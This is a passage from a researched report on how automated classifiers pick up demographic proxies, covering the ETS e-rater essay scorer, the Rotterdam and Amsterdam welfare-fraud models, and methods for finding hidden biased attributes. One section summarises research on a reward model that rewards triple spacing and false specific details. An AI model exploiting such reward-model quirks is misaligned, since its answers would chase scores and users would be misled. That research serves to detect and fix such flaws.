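ETS regards differences of up to 0.05 as desirable and up to 0.10 as acceptable. Only mainland China exceeds the acceptable limit in the table, and it does so by a wide margin. On argument essays, e-rater also gave African American test-takers lower scores than human raters did, by as much as 0.18 standard deviations in one evaluation. The average difference over all test-takers in that evaluation was only 0.01 for issue essays and 0.02 for argument essays, so a developer who checked only the overall figures would have missed the problem.

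Bridgeman and colleagues suggest that coaching schools in mainland China encourage students to memorise long passages of generic, grammatical prose. Human raters are trained to mark such passages down when they are off topic, and e-rater is worse at recognising them. Two findings support this explanation. The gap is smaller on argument essays, where a prepared passage is harder to use, and it does not appear in Taiwan, which shares a language with the mainland. However, mainland coaching schools can't easily explain why e-rater tended to inflate the scores of students from Taiwan, Korea and Hong Kong, as well as mainland China, in a 2012 study of TOEFL essays described by The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet.

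A more direct clue is that the feature values for issue essays from mainland China showed more language errors than average, but also greater length, more discourse elements and more sophisticated words. ETS then asked five expert raters to re-mark 403 essays by test-takers from mainland China and Taiwan and by African American test-takers, choosing those on which e-rater and the original rater had disagreed most. *Understanding Average Score Differences Between e-rater and Humans for Demographic-Based Groups* (Ramineni, Williamson and Weng, 2014) concluded from this review that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, overvalued length and occasionally undervalued content.

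Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, trace part of the disagreement between e-rater and human raters to e-rater's use of a weighted sum. Human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up all its features. For example, a rater might give no more than 3 to any essay whose errors obscure its meaning, while a weighted sum might add 4.6 for length, structure and vocabulary and subtract 0.8 for errors, giving 3.8. Because strength in one feature can always make up for weakness in another, a group of writers who combine long essays with many errors will score higher with the sum than with human raters, even if the weights work well for everyone else.

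The training label also cannot explain the gap by itself, because the label was a human score and the gap is how far the program's scores differ from the human scores. Ramineni and Williamson leave open whether the program, the human raters or both were at fault, and found that the structure of the scale strongly influenced how people marked.

ETS responded by using e-rater only as a check. If e-rater's score is within half a point of the human rater's, the human score stands. Otherwise a second person reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. ETS expected 41 per cent of issue essays and 47 per cent of argument essays to need a second reading. ETS also developed software that detects passages resembling other test-takers' essays.

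The check greatly reduces a bias without quite removing it. Suppose an essay deserves a 3, human raters give it 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 per cent, and e-rater wrongly gives it 3.7. A human score of 4 stands, because it is close to e-rater's. A score of 3 or 2 triggers a second reading, which on average leaves the 3 unchanged and raises the 2 to 2.5. The expected result is

0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 3.1

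so an error of 0.7 in e-rater becomes an error of 0.1 in the reported score. That fits ETS's finding of no worrying group differences under this arrangement. ETS also tested the check by deliberately biasing e-rater. *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014) reports that the need for extra readings rose by between 5 and 8 per cent, and that agreement between the final writing scores increased. Extra readings probably account for the improvement, since an average of two human scores is more reliable than one.

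Replacing the hand-built features might not solve the problem. ETS researchers told The Hechinger Report that essay scores from ChatGPT were biased in the other direction, against Asian Americans.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Unlike the ETS program, which ETS examined itself, Rotterdam's welfare fraud model came under outside scrutiny. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, examined it with the magazine WIRED, and published the results in March 2023. The city had built the model with the consulting firm Accenture and had used it since 2017 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. Each year, the city selected the recipients with the highest scores for investigation, an average of 1,000 people. Some investigations involved only documents, while others included home visits in which, by some accounts, officials counted toothbrushes.

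The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, marital status, neighbourhood, language skills, records of appointments and caseworkers' subjective judgements, some about a person's appearance. It combined them with 500 boosted trees. Each tree tested up to nine conditions, such as whether the person was female, and the model converted the sum of the trees' outputs to a score between 0 and 1. A trait could therefore raise one person's score and lower another's, depending on their other inputs.

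The training examples were people whom the city had already investigated. The "fraud" label covered both deliberate and unintentional breaches of the rules, so the model could not learn to tell them apart. This labelling may have raised the scores of people with poor Dutch, if they made more mistakes on forms.

The journalists took almost two years to get the model. The city first released the code, the list of variables and its own evaluations, and later the trained model. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. When Lighthouse Reports inspected the file containing the charts, it found the real training records, without names or postcodes, in the file's source code. The city confirmed it had disclosed them by mistake. The journalists kept them for the analysis and planned to delete them after publication.

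They used the model and the records to test the effect of gender, making two copies of the data and setting everyone to male in one and female in the other. They scored every row in both copies and compared the results, treating the top 10 per cent of scores as high risk. Every other characteristic stayed the same, so any difference came from the gender field. They repeated this for the other variables, and also ran the tests on artificial records in case the results depended on using the model's own training data.

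They compared this with a simpler measure, how often real men and women in the data were rated high risk. Suppose that 14 per cent of the real women and 8 per cent of the real men are above the threshold, but the figures for the two altered copies are 12 and 10 per cent. The gender field then accounts for about 2 points of the 6-point gap. The other 4 come from features that differ between men and women, such as whether they have children. A latent attribute would appear mainly in those 4 points, which an experiment that changed only one field would miss.

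Lighthouse Reports therefore also changed several traits together. One profile was a mother in financial difficulty. Another, built from more than a dozen variables about residence, was a migrant man in crowded housing in an ethnically mixed neighbourhood. Both profiles' scores rose as the journalists added traits, and rose further when they made the person young and a poor speaker of Dutch. Across all the experiments, the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people, people with housemates, people short of money and people with addictions.

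Lighthouse Reports and WIRED concluded that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. The evidence for gender discrimination is direct because gender was an input. For ethnicity, the journalists had to rely on proxies, and the language fields were the strongest of these. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, regards selection by language as indirect discrimination by origin.

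The tests could not establish that the higher scores were mistaken, because Lighthouse Reports had no figures on how often each group had actually broken the rules. The training records were also unrepresentative of all recipients and tended to have higher scores. But the model's overall accuracy offered little benefit to weigh against the harm. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 per cent better at finding fraud than random selection. If 10 per cent of random investigations found a breach, 15 per cent of those chosen by the model would.

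According to the Pulitzer Center, a journalism funder, Accenture had earlier promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" from Rotterdam's system, and an alderman had said that neither its inputs nor its outputs were biased. The city's code included a script to test whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

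Accounts differ on why Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021. The city told Lighthouse Reports that internal assessments had found bias it could not remove. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED attribute the decision to external auditors' findings that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results. Responding to the investigation, the city's director of income said Rotterdam had released so much material in order to be open and to learn from others' findings.

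### Amsterdam's attempt to check first

Amsterdam tried to avoid this outcome when it built Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for further investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It tested and corrected the model before running a pilot, so this is the closest thing on record to a field trial of checking before deployment. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes the project in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation published in 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*.

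Smart Check used only 15 features, none of which recorded gender or ethnic background. It was an explainable boosting machine, a model that fits a separate curve to each feature and adds up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. An inspector can plot each curve to see how the score changes with that feature. The designers knew the features could still be proxies for demographic groups.

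The training labels again came from past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels involved subjective judgement. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of recipients.

The city looked for bias by running the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Whether the first model was biased, and against whom, depended on the measure of bias. The table compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

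| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

On the second measure the model was worse for Dutch applicants, and on the other three it was worse for non-Dutch ones. The measures are connected. If s is the share flagged, f is the share of flags that are wrong and b is the share of applicants who deserve investigation, the last row of the table is

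s × f / (1 − b)

The city's figures imply that b was about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for non-Dutch ones, at least in the judgement of its staff. If two groups had the same s and f but different values of b, the last measure would differ unless the model made no false accusations. This arithmetic rules out equality on all the measures at once, but a poor model can still improve on several of them together. It therefore does not support Lighthouse Reports' claim that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

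Amsterdam chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers whom the model was meant to replace wrongly investigated women more often than men, and non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

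The city corrected the model by changing how much each training case counted. For example, imagined data might contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. Among the cases that deserved investigation, each Western one would count 1.25 times and each non-Western one 0.83 times, with the two weights swapped for the other cases. Half of each group's weighted total would then deserve investigation, so a model would no longer gain accuracy just by recognising nationality. Amsterdam's weights worked in this direction, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. But the city did not try to correct any other bias, and a gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew (last row of the table).

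In the pilot, from June to August 2023, the corrected model screened all new applications, and this time the investigations were real. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, but they were barely more likely than before to find a faulty application. The city dropped the project in November 2023.

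Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess investigations to a threshold set too low, which would be unsurprising for a model trained mostly on suspicious cases. It has no firm explanation for the reversed bias. One possibility is that the correction had only offset some proxies for nationality with others, and a change in who applied could upset that balance.

Chance is another possible explanation. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for its finding that the model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men. If 500 men and 500 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 18.3 per cent of the women. That difference of 3.3 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so chance could explain it. With 5,000 of each, the margin would be about 1.5 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

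The checks before deployment caught a serious bias before it could harm anyone, but they failed to predict how the corrected model would behave on new applicants. Only a live pilot revealed that. The pilot was also flawed, because the model completely replaced the caseworkers and there were no caseworker decisions to compare with its own. Having caseworkers screen a random sample of applications would have shown whether their errors had shifted too.

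Amsterdam was unusually open, releasing its code and documents as soon as Lighthouse Reports asked. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for eight demographic characteristics, before and after the correction. The journalists therefore had to rely on the city's calculations. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its new figures differed from those in its own bias report, though they led to the same conclusions.

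### Combinations, single features and missing cases

Only some of these attributes came from combinations of features.

| System | Attribute | Probable source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Gender, through "women's" and college names | Single features |
| Amazon | Gender, through verbs | Combination, on one anonymous person's account |
| e-rater | Test-takers in mainland China | Combination of length, structure, vocabulary and errors |
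| e-rater | African American test-takers | Not established |
| Rotterdam | Gender and age | Single features that the city chose to include |
| Rotterdam | Ethnicity | Language fields, probably with residence and housing |
| Amsterdam | Nationality | Combination or single proxy among 15 features, possibly also the labels |

The evidence for a combination of features is strongest for e-rater, because ETS published group averages for its features as well as its scores. In the Amsterdam case, the tests that Lighthouse Reports describes do not separate the effects of the features from those of the labels, so the model may partly have copied bias in the caseworkers' judgements.

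These records can't show how common such attributes are. Of the dozens of cities Lighthouse Reports contacted, only Rotterdam handed over a working model with its code. The newsroom chose Rotterdam for that access, and Lighthouse Reports (2023) says the city's practices were not especially novel. More than 100 requests for information in a dozen countries produced no comparable access. The Amazon case became public because insiders talked to a reporter, and the e-rater findings come from ETS's studies of its own scores.

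Operators who never look for group differences leave no record of them. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias. The known cases could be worse than average, because reporters pursue systems they suspect, or better than average, because careful operators keep more documents and release them more readily. Estimating how often group differences occur would require running the same tests on a random sample of deployed systems.

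## Search methods that look for unnamed attributes before release

Most of these audits began when someone suspected a particular attribute, such as dialect, gender or nationality, and compared scores across its groups. A tester examining a classifier before release may not have a specific attribute in mind, so this section sorts the search methods by what the tester must already suspect. Two need a named attribute and data about it. Another needs only a list of protected categories, such as race and religion. The most open-ended methods use a language model to propose attributes that nobody has named.

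### The strongest proxy for a named attribute

We knew which fifty of the 200 terms in the earlier model tracked dialect, but in a real model nobody knows which terms to combine. Even just keeping or dropping each of 200 terms allows about 10⁶⁰ combinations. Yeom and colleagues devised a search that finds the strongest proxy without trying them one by one. The tester supplies the model's weights and a sample of records in which the attribute is known, and the search returns a fraction α for every feature. These fractions define the component that most influences the output among those whose association with the attribute reaches a chosen minimum.

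The method is easiest to understand geometrically. Each weighted term is an arrow whose length is the term's standard deviation. The angle between two arrows represents their correlation, so uncorrelated terms are at right angles and perfectly correlated ones point the same way. The attribute is also an arrow, and a component's association is the squared cosine of the angle between them. A component's influence is its squared length divided by the squared length of the whole model's arrow. All components with enough association therefore lie inside a cone around the attribute's arrow, or inside a matching cone in the opposite direction if the correlation is negative. The method looks for the longest arrow that the model's terms can form inside either cone.

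Suppose a model has two terms. The first runs 3 units in the attribute's direction and 4 units to one side. The second runs 2 units in the attribute's direction and 1 unit to the other side.

| Component | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Second term | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Both terms in full | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 56 per cent of the first term, all of the second | 0.90 | 0.44 |

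With a minimum association of 0.9, only the last component qualifies. It is a mixture of the two terms in which the parts perpendicular to the attribute's direction mostly cancel, so it aligns more closely with the attribute than either term does.

For a component P and an attribute Z, the exact problem is to

maximise Var(P), with every α between 0 and 1 and Corr(P, Z) ≥ √ε

where ε is the minimum association. A second run looks for correlations of −√ε or below. If neither run finds a component with enough influence, the model has no proxy at those thresholds. The difficulty is that maximising a length is not a convex problem. A program that improves a mixture step by step can stop at one that is longer than its neighbours but not the longest overall.

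Yeom and colleagues therefore also give an approximate version, which maximises the sum of the separate lengths:

α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ

Here cⱼ is the standard deviation of weighted term j. This turns the search into a second-order cone program, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly and reliably.

Arrows laid end to end never reach further than their combined length, so the sum of the lengths gives an upper bound on influence. If that bound is below the influence threshold, the model has no proxy. A bound above the threshold does not prove that there is one. In the two-term example, the bound is 0.74 but the true maximum is 0.44, so a tester using a threshold of 0.6 would get a false alarm. Calculating the returned component's actual influence would show that it is not a proxy, but another component might still be.

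The overestimate grows with the number of uncorrelated terms. For the fifty dialect terms in the earlier model, the approximate influence would be 12.5 instead of 0.25. On an n-gram model with thousands of terms, the approximate search would therefore raise many false alarms and rarely clear the model.

To exempt a justified feature under the rule described earlier, an operator can run two modified searches. One fixes the exempt feature's α at zero and looks for a proxy among the remaining features. The other keeps the feature but raises the minimum association to the feature's own association plus the tolerance. A proxy found in either search is not exempt.

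### Results on police and census data

Yeom and colleagues tested the search on two law-enforcement datasets. The first came from Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the police used to score people's risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or perpetrator. Its eight inputs included age, arrests for violent offences and gang membership. The researchers had the scores but not the model, so they trained a linear regression on data from 290,085 people to imitate it. The regression explained about 80 per cent of the variance in the scores. The table shows the strongest proxies for race that either version of the search found.

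| Minimum association with race | Largest influence found |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 |

The model passes with both thresholds at 0.05 but fails with a minimum association of 0.03. When the researchers exempted gang membership, every remaining component had an association with race below 0.033, so they concluded that much of the proxy use came from that one variable. The search could not examine the fifth of the variance that the imitation did not reproduce. If the police had recorded gang membership more readily for black people, the exemption would also have allowed that bias.

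The second dataset combined census and crime figures for 1,994 American communities. Yeom and colleagues trained a linear model with 90 inputs to predict violent crime, and defined the attribute as the percentage of black residents minus the percentage of white residents. This attribute had an association of 0.48 with the crime rate and 0.65 with the model's predictions. Its association was 0.73 with the strongest single input and 0.85 with a component of 58 inputs, which had an influence of 0.34.

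Another component had an association of 0.40, and its variance was 14.5 times that of the model's output (an influence of 14.5). The output varied less because other terms cancelled most of the component's variation. Exempting any one input made little difference, since related inputs formed proxies that were nearly as strong.

The searches took less than a second. An n-gram model with 10,000 features would need a table of 100 million covariances, which an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Getting enough labelled text may be harder. Suppose 10,000 uncorrelated features of equal variance have no real connection with dialect. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, about half will have a slight positive correlation with the dialect by chance, and a component made from those features will have an association of roughly 0.24. A tester should therefore recalculate the association on tweets that the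 search did not use.

### Predicting the attribute from the same features

A simpler test uses the same data but ignores the classifier's weights. The tester trains a new model to predict the attribute from the classifier's features. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) calls the property this test measures proxy capacity and distinguishes it from proxy use, where the classifier's output depends on the proxy.

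They recommend testing with the same type of model as the one in use, so that the test can detect the same kinds of feature combinations. In one of their examples, a school admits only boys until a certain year and then becomes mixed. Everyone who attended and is above a certain age must be male, though neither attendance nor age alone reveals a person's sex. A decision tree can find this rule from the two features together.

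A single overall figure can miss a strong proxy. Weerts and colleagues examined the Adult dataset, which holds census information on 48,842 Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mutual information between sex and relationship to the householder was only 0.271. Yet 19,715 of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband" were male. The figure was low because other categories, such as "not in family", contained many people of both sexes. A tester should also check whether the new model predicts the attribute with near certainty for some records, even if its average accuracy is modest.

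Success in the capacity test shows that the attribute is available to the classifier, not that the classifier uses it. Weerts and colleagues point out that photographs of faces contain information about skin colour, but a program trained on them need not use it to anyone's disadvantage. A penalty on complexity may also lead a model to rely on other, more informative features. The experiments on authors' fingerprints showed that high capacity is common in text, so the capacity test alone would flag many harmless classifiers.

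A failed search can be more informative if the classifier is a weighted sum. Every component is then a linear combination of the features, so none can predict the attribute better than the best linear prediction from those features. If that prediction explains only 2 per cent of the attribute's variance, no component can explain 5 per cent, apart from sampling error.

Weerts and colleagues suggest two ways to establish whether a model uses a proxy. One is to read the proxy's coefficient in a linear model, which is unreliable when the proxy may be a suppressor. The other is to change the proxy and see whether the output changes. This works for a word such as "women's" in a CV, but they acknowledge that it is difficult for writing style, because the tester would need versions of the CV that differ only in style.

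Weerts and colleagues argue that in a clear case of direct discrimination under European law, a claimant would have to show both an "inextricable link" between the proxy and the protected characteristic and a significant effect on the outcome. Direct discrimination generally cannot be justified. It is unclear how large a combination of features the courts would accept as such a proxy. Weerts and colleagues also warn developers that passing their tests does not certify a model as non-discriminatory.

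A developer who finds high capacity might try to remove the attribute from the data. An experiment with neural networks suggests that this can fail. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained one network to estimate the age of Twitter users from their tweets, then trained a second model to identify a tweet's author from the first network's internal representation of the tweet. The second model was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for always guessing the most common of the 151 authors.

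Song and Shmatikov next penalised the first network whenever an opposing model could identify the author. Identification fell only to 34 per cent, while accuracy on age fell from 76 to 58 per cent. In a similar experiment on Yelp reviews, the penalty lowered accuracy on the main task by one point and reduced identification from 33 to 27 per cent. A further transformation of the representation raised identification to 31 per cent.

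These results concern what can be read from a network's internal layer, which is closer to capacity than to use. A hand-built classifier has no learned layer to clean, so its developer would have to delete or alter features instead. Verma's deletion probe on the ISOT news corpus suggests that this may achieve little when hundreds of other features carry the same information.

### Screening words against a list of categories

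A tester who has no data on authors can still look for suspicious words. *NLPGuard* (Greco, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that automates this search. It takes a classifier, the classifier's training data and a collection of unlabelled texts. The program ranks the words that contribute most to the classifier's decisions, determines which of them refer to protected categories, and edits the training data so that a retrained classifier will rely less on those words.

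In their main experiment, Greco and colleagues used a version of the neural network BERT trained to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia. The program examined the 36,148 comments that this classifier had labelled toxic, averaged each word's contribution over all its occurrences and kept the top 400 words. The researchers then compared several ways of deciding whether a word referred to any of the nine characteristics protected by the UK's Equality Act 2010.

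| Who or what judged the words | Words marked as protected | Share of the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 72 | 18% |
| Second expert | 66 | 17% |
| Language model (GPT-3.5) | 93 | 23% |
| Crowdworkers, by majority | 108 | 27% |
| Fixed dictionary of 51 terms | 9 | 2% |

The experts were members of the research team. They agreed with each other at 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model's agreement with them was 0.67 and 0.56, and the crowdworkers' was 0.48 and 0.44. The model was therefore a better substitute for the experts than the crowdworkers were, though it marked about a third more words than the experts did. It also recognised indirect references such as "headscarf".

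The running time depends mostly on the method that ranks the words. Of the two methods Greco and colleagues tried, integrated gradients took about 0.2 seconds per explanation and SHAP took about 30. At those rates, explaining 36,148 comments would take about two hours with integrated gradients and about twelve days with SHAP. A linear n-gram classifier needs neither method, because each n-gram's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value.

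Deleting the marked words from the training data and retraining reduced the number of protected words in the top 400 from 93 to 40, of which 19 were new. In a separate test on political sentiment, the same treatment did not change the number of protected words, which stayed at 16 of the top 200 negative words and 11 of the top 200 positive ones. Only two protected words in each group came from the original list, so other protected words had taken the place of nearly all the deleted ones.

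Substitution is harder to notice when the replacement words do not refer to a protected category. "Whilst" does not refer to nationality, "executed" does not refer to men, and "be" does not refer to race. A screener who judges each word separately can be right about every word and still miss the protected attribute they indicate together.

The ranking also tends to place diffuse combinations low, because the program averages each word's contribution over its occurrences. A word that adds 1.5 to the score in each of ten texts ranks above a word that adds 0.02 in each of 10,000, even though the first adds only 15 in total and the second adds 200. Greco and colleagues also measured fairness by counting the protected words among the most important ones. A classifier could improve on this measure while the gap between groups of authors stayed the same.

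A tester could instead ask the language model which group uses each word more often. The model might well recognise "iont" as African-American English. But one group or another uses a large share of any vocabulary slightly more often, so to make the answers useful the tester would have to combine them with the weights and the correlations between words, which would be a rough version of the proxy search.

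The screen can also raise false alarms, because it ignores context. "Black" may refer to race in one sentence and to the colour of a desk in another. When Greco and colleagues repeated the labelling with example sentences, the results overlapped with the originals by 75 per cent.

### Letting a language model propose the attribute

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a method that does not start from a list of suspected attributes. The paper applies it to a reward model, a neural network that scores chatbot answers. Developers use these scores to train the chatbot. The method only requires submitting texts and reading their scores, so in principle it would also work on a classifier built from hand-made features.

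The tester chooses a topic, and a language model writes questions that users might ask about it. Several chatbots answer the questions, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the answers alongside their scores and suggests, in plain words, attributes that the higher-scoring answers share. Wang and colleagues collected about 28 suggestions at this stage and had a language model merge the similar ones.

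To test a candidate, a language model rewrites the same answer with and without the attribute, changing as little else as possible. The strength of the reward model's preference for attribute A is

R(A) = average of (score with A − score without A)

A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges which version of each answer is better. An attribute counts as a bias if R(A) is positive and the judge picks the version with the attribute less than half the time. The program sends the most promising candidates back to a language model for variations and repeats the test. It then tests the remaining candidates on new questions, using three different rewriting models and a statistical correction for the number of candidates.

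Wang and colleagues ran this search on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. They found 17 candidate biases in 7 of the 20 topics. On a final test set, 10 of these were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about political opinions.

The search reached this attribute almost by accident. One sampled answer contained a typing error, which led the language model to suggest "minor spelling or typographical errors" as an attribute. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with such errors, and even lower scores to answers with repeated words. The next variation, extra spacing, raised the score by an average of 0.91 in that round, and the one after that was triple spacing.

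Some of the other biases are less obviously faults. For example, the reward model favoured answers that suggested professional help to people distressed by a conspiracy theory, while the judge preferred answers without the suggestion. "Bias" here means a disagreement with one judge, although Wang and colleagues also kept only the candidates they considered undesirable.

They also planted preferences for three simple attributes, such as bulleted lists, to check whether the language model would suggest them. It could do so even when random noise was much larger than the planted effect. It did best when only some of the sampled answers had the attribute, and it is unlikely to suggest an attribute that none of them have. Each condition had only ten trials, so the success rates are imprecise.

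Diffuse attributes such as a dialect or house style are a problem for this method because they require major rewriting, and Wang and colleagues told the language model to avoid attributes that do. This instruction makes the tests cleaner, since an extensive rewrite changes many things at once.

A suggested attribute may also describe only part of the reward model's preference. Using the method on questions about invented events, Wang and colleagues found that the reward model favoured answers containing an uncited quotation from a named official. They then tested a broader attribute of their own, which was the presence of specific but false details about the event. It raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred those answers only 16 per cent of the time. The judge was the main expense, so they limited the study to one family of reward models.

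### Describing the difference between two collections

An older approach does without rewriting. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, built a system called D5 that describes how two collections of texts differ. The user supplies the collections and states the purpose of the comparison. GPT-3 reads samples from both and proposes 60 descriptions, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia". A smaller language model then estimates how well each description h fits each text. The validity of the description is

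V(h) = average fit in collection A − average fit in collection B

and the system keeps descriptions with a p-value of at most 0.001.

To examine an abuse detector, a tester could take tweets that people have labelled harmless and put those with high scores in one collection and those with low scores in the other. If the tweets were not all labelled harmless, the main difference would be that one collection contained more abuse. Zhong and colleagues include a related use in their set of 675 problems, comparing inputs that a model classifies correctly with those it gets wrong. They report that D5 found error patterns this way.

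Another test of D5 used 300 artificial problems with known answers. The two collections in each problem differed in one relevant way, such as topic, and in a more obvious but irrelevant way, such as language. The system was right 12 per cent more often when it was given the purpose of the comparison. This helps testers who know what kind of difference to look for, but those who don't can state only a general purpose.

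D5 calculates its p-values on the same half of the data that it uses to generate the descriptions, so a tester should confirm them on the other half. Detecting small differences takes many texts. If a description fits 60 per cent of the high-scoring tweets and 40 per cent of the low-scoring ones, 200 tweets from each collection are normally enough to reach the significance threshold. If it fits 52.5 and 47.5 per cent, a tester needs about 1,900 from each. Zhong and colleagues add that the correlations their system finds need not be causal.

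HypotheSAEs (2025) searches the texts more systematically than a language model reading samples. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents each text by a few active features from a long list. These features are learned, but each tends to correspond to one recognisable idea. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the remaining steps. A statistical method such as LASSO, a linear regression with an L1 penalty, selects the features that best predict a target. A language model then describes how the texts that activate each feature most strongly differ from those that do not activate it.

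The 2026 paper adds an option to control for known variables during selection. For an abuse detector, the tester could use the classifier's score as the target and the human label as the control, which would select features that help predict the score after controlling for the label. An L1 penalty can drop similar features, so the tester might see only some of the features that make up a dialect or house style.

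Sparse autoencoders can pick up very small details in text, including the kind that make up part of a publisher's house style. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists differences between several language models' answers, including malformed characters and particular punctuation marks at the ends of sentences.

The descriptions need checking, since a language model can be wrong about what a feature responds to. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains a common test, in which a language model receives only the description and predicts where in a text the feature will be active. The correlation between predicted and real activity measures the description's accuracy. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that a method that generates hypotheses on a large scale should also test them on that scale.

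None of these experiments used an n-gram abuse detector. Yeom and colleagues tested linear models, but on police and census records. Greco and colleagues tested BERT, and Wang and colleagues tested a neural reward model. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a visual tool that relates a text classifier's predictions and errors to sparse features, and notes that HypotheSAEs does not focus on analysing classifiers. The methods should transfer to hand-built classifiers because they need only texts and scores, but their success rate on such classifiers is unknown.

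### The checks applied to an abuse detector

Suppose a platform is about to release an abuse detector, a logistic regression on 10,000 word n-grams. The detector has three faults that its developers don't know about. It gives a large weight to "gay", it raises the scores of text about football, and it gives higher scores to African-American English through small weights on a thousand spellings and phrases. The table lists the checks in order of increasing effort.

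| Check | Texts needed | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Word screening | Unlabelled tweets | 400 short questions to a language model |
| Capacity test | 20,000 tweets with dialect estimates | Training one more logistic regression |
| Proxy search | The same 20,000 tweets | 100 million covariances and two optimisation runs |
| Language-model proposals | 400 harmless tweets, half with high scores | 24,000 judgements for 60 descriptions, then rewriting |

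Word screening would catch "gay" within about an hour. It would probably miss "football" and "commentator", which refer to no protected category, and it would miss nearly all of the dialect n-grams because they rank below the top 400. A developer who stopped here would fix one fault and might conclude that the detector was sound.

The capacity test requires the tester to think of dialect and to obtain estimates of it, for example from Blodgett and colleagues' model. The test would almost certainly succeed, because word n-grams represent spelling and some grammar directly. Success would not prove a fault, but it would justify the next check. The tester could also measure how well the detector's score alone predicts dialect among harmless tweets. A strong relationship would show that the output tracks dialect, but a weak one could still result from dialect-related components that cancel each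 other out.

The proxy search should find the thousand n-grams as a group. The tester would run it on half of the tweets and recalculate the association on the other half. If the association fell from 0.45 to 0.30, for example, chance would explain some of the original figure but not most of it. The tester could also combine the weighted terms for all swear words into one and exempt it. Any remaining proxy would have to come from spelling, grammar or other vocabulary. The 2019 audit of abuse detectors left open whether one would remain.

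The tester should use the exemption only for diagnosis. Many of the swear words are harmless in the dialect, so permanently exempting them would excuse part of the fault. Because the dialect estimates come from word counts, the tester should also check the result on a few hundred tweets from authors who have stated their background.

The football fault would remain, since nobody had named it. Language-model proposals would probably find it, because "is about football" is easy to put into words and to judge. The tester could then rewrite harmless football tweets to be about cookery and compare the scores. Unlike Wang and colleagues, a tester with a linear detector can break down each change in score exactly, n-gram by n-gram, and see whether the football words or some accidental change in the rewriting caused it.

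The language model might also describe the high-scoring tweets as "informal" or as using "non-standard spelling". That could lead a tester who had not thought of dialect to obtain dialect estimates and run the proxy search. The model would be much less likely to suggest the wealth of the writers' neighbourhoods, which a reader cannot see in a tweet. Somebody would have to link the tweets to outside data to find that, much as Gururangan and colleagues matched school newspapers with census records.

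## Tests with planted cues: what explanation tools and people find

We know the three faults in that invented abuse detector only because we made them up, but the developers of a real classifier have no such list. If a check returns only "football", they cannot tell whether it found the only fault or missed others. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting a cue, which means putting an artificial regularity into the training data. They confirm that the classifier has learned it, then test whether a tool or a person finds it.

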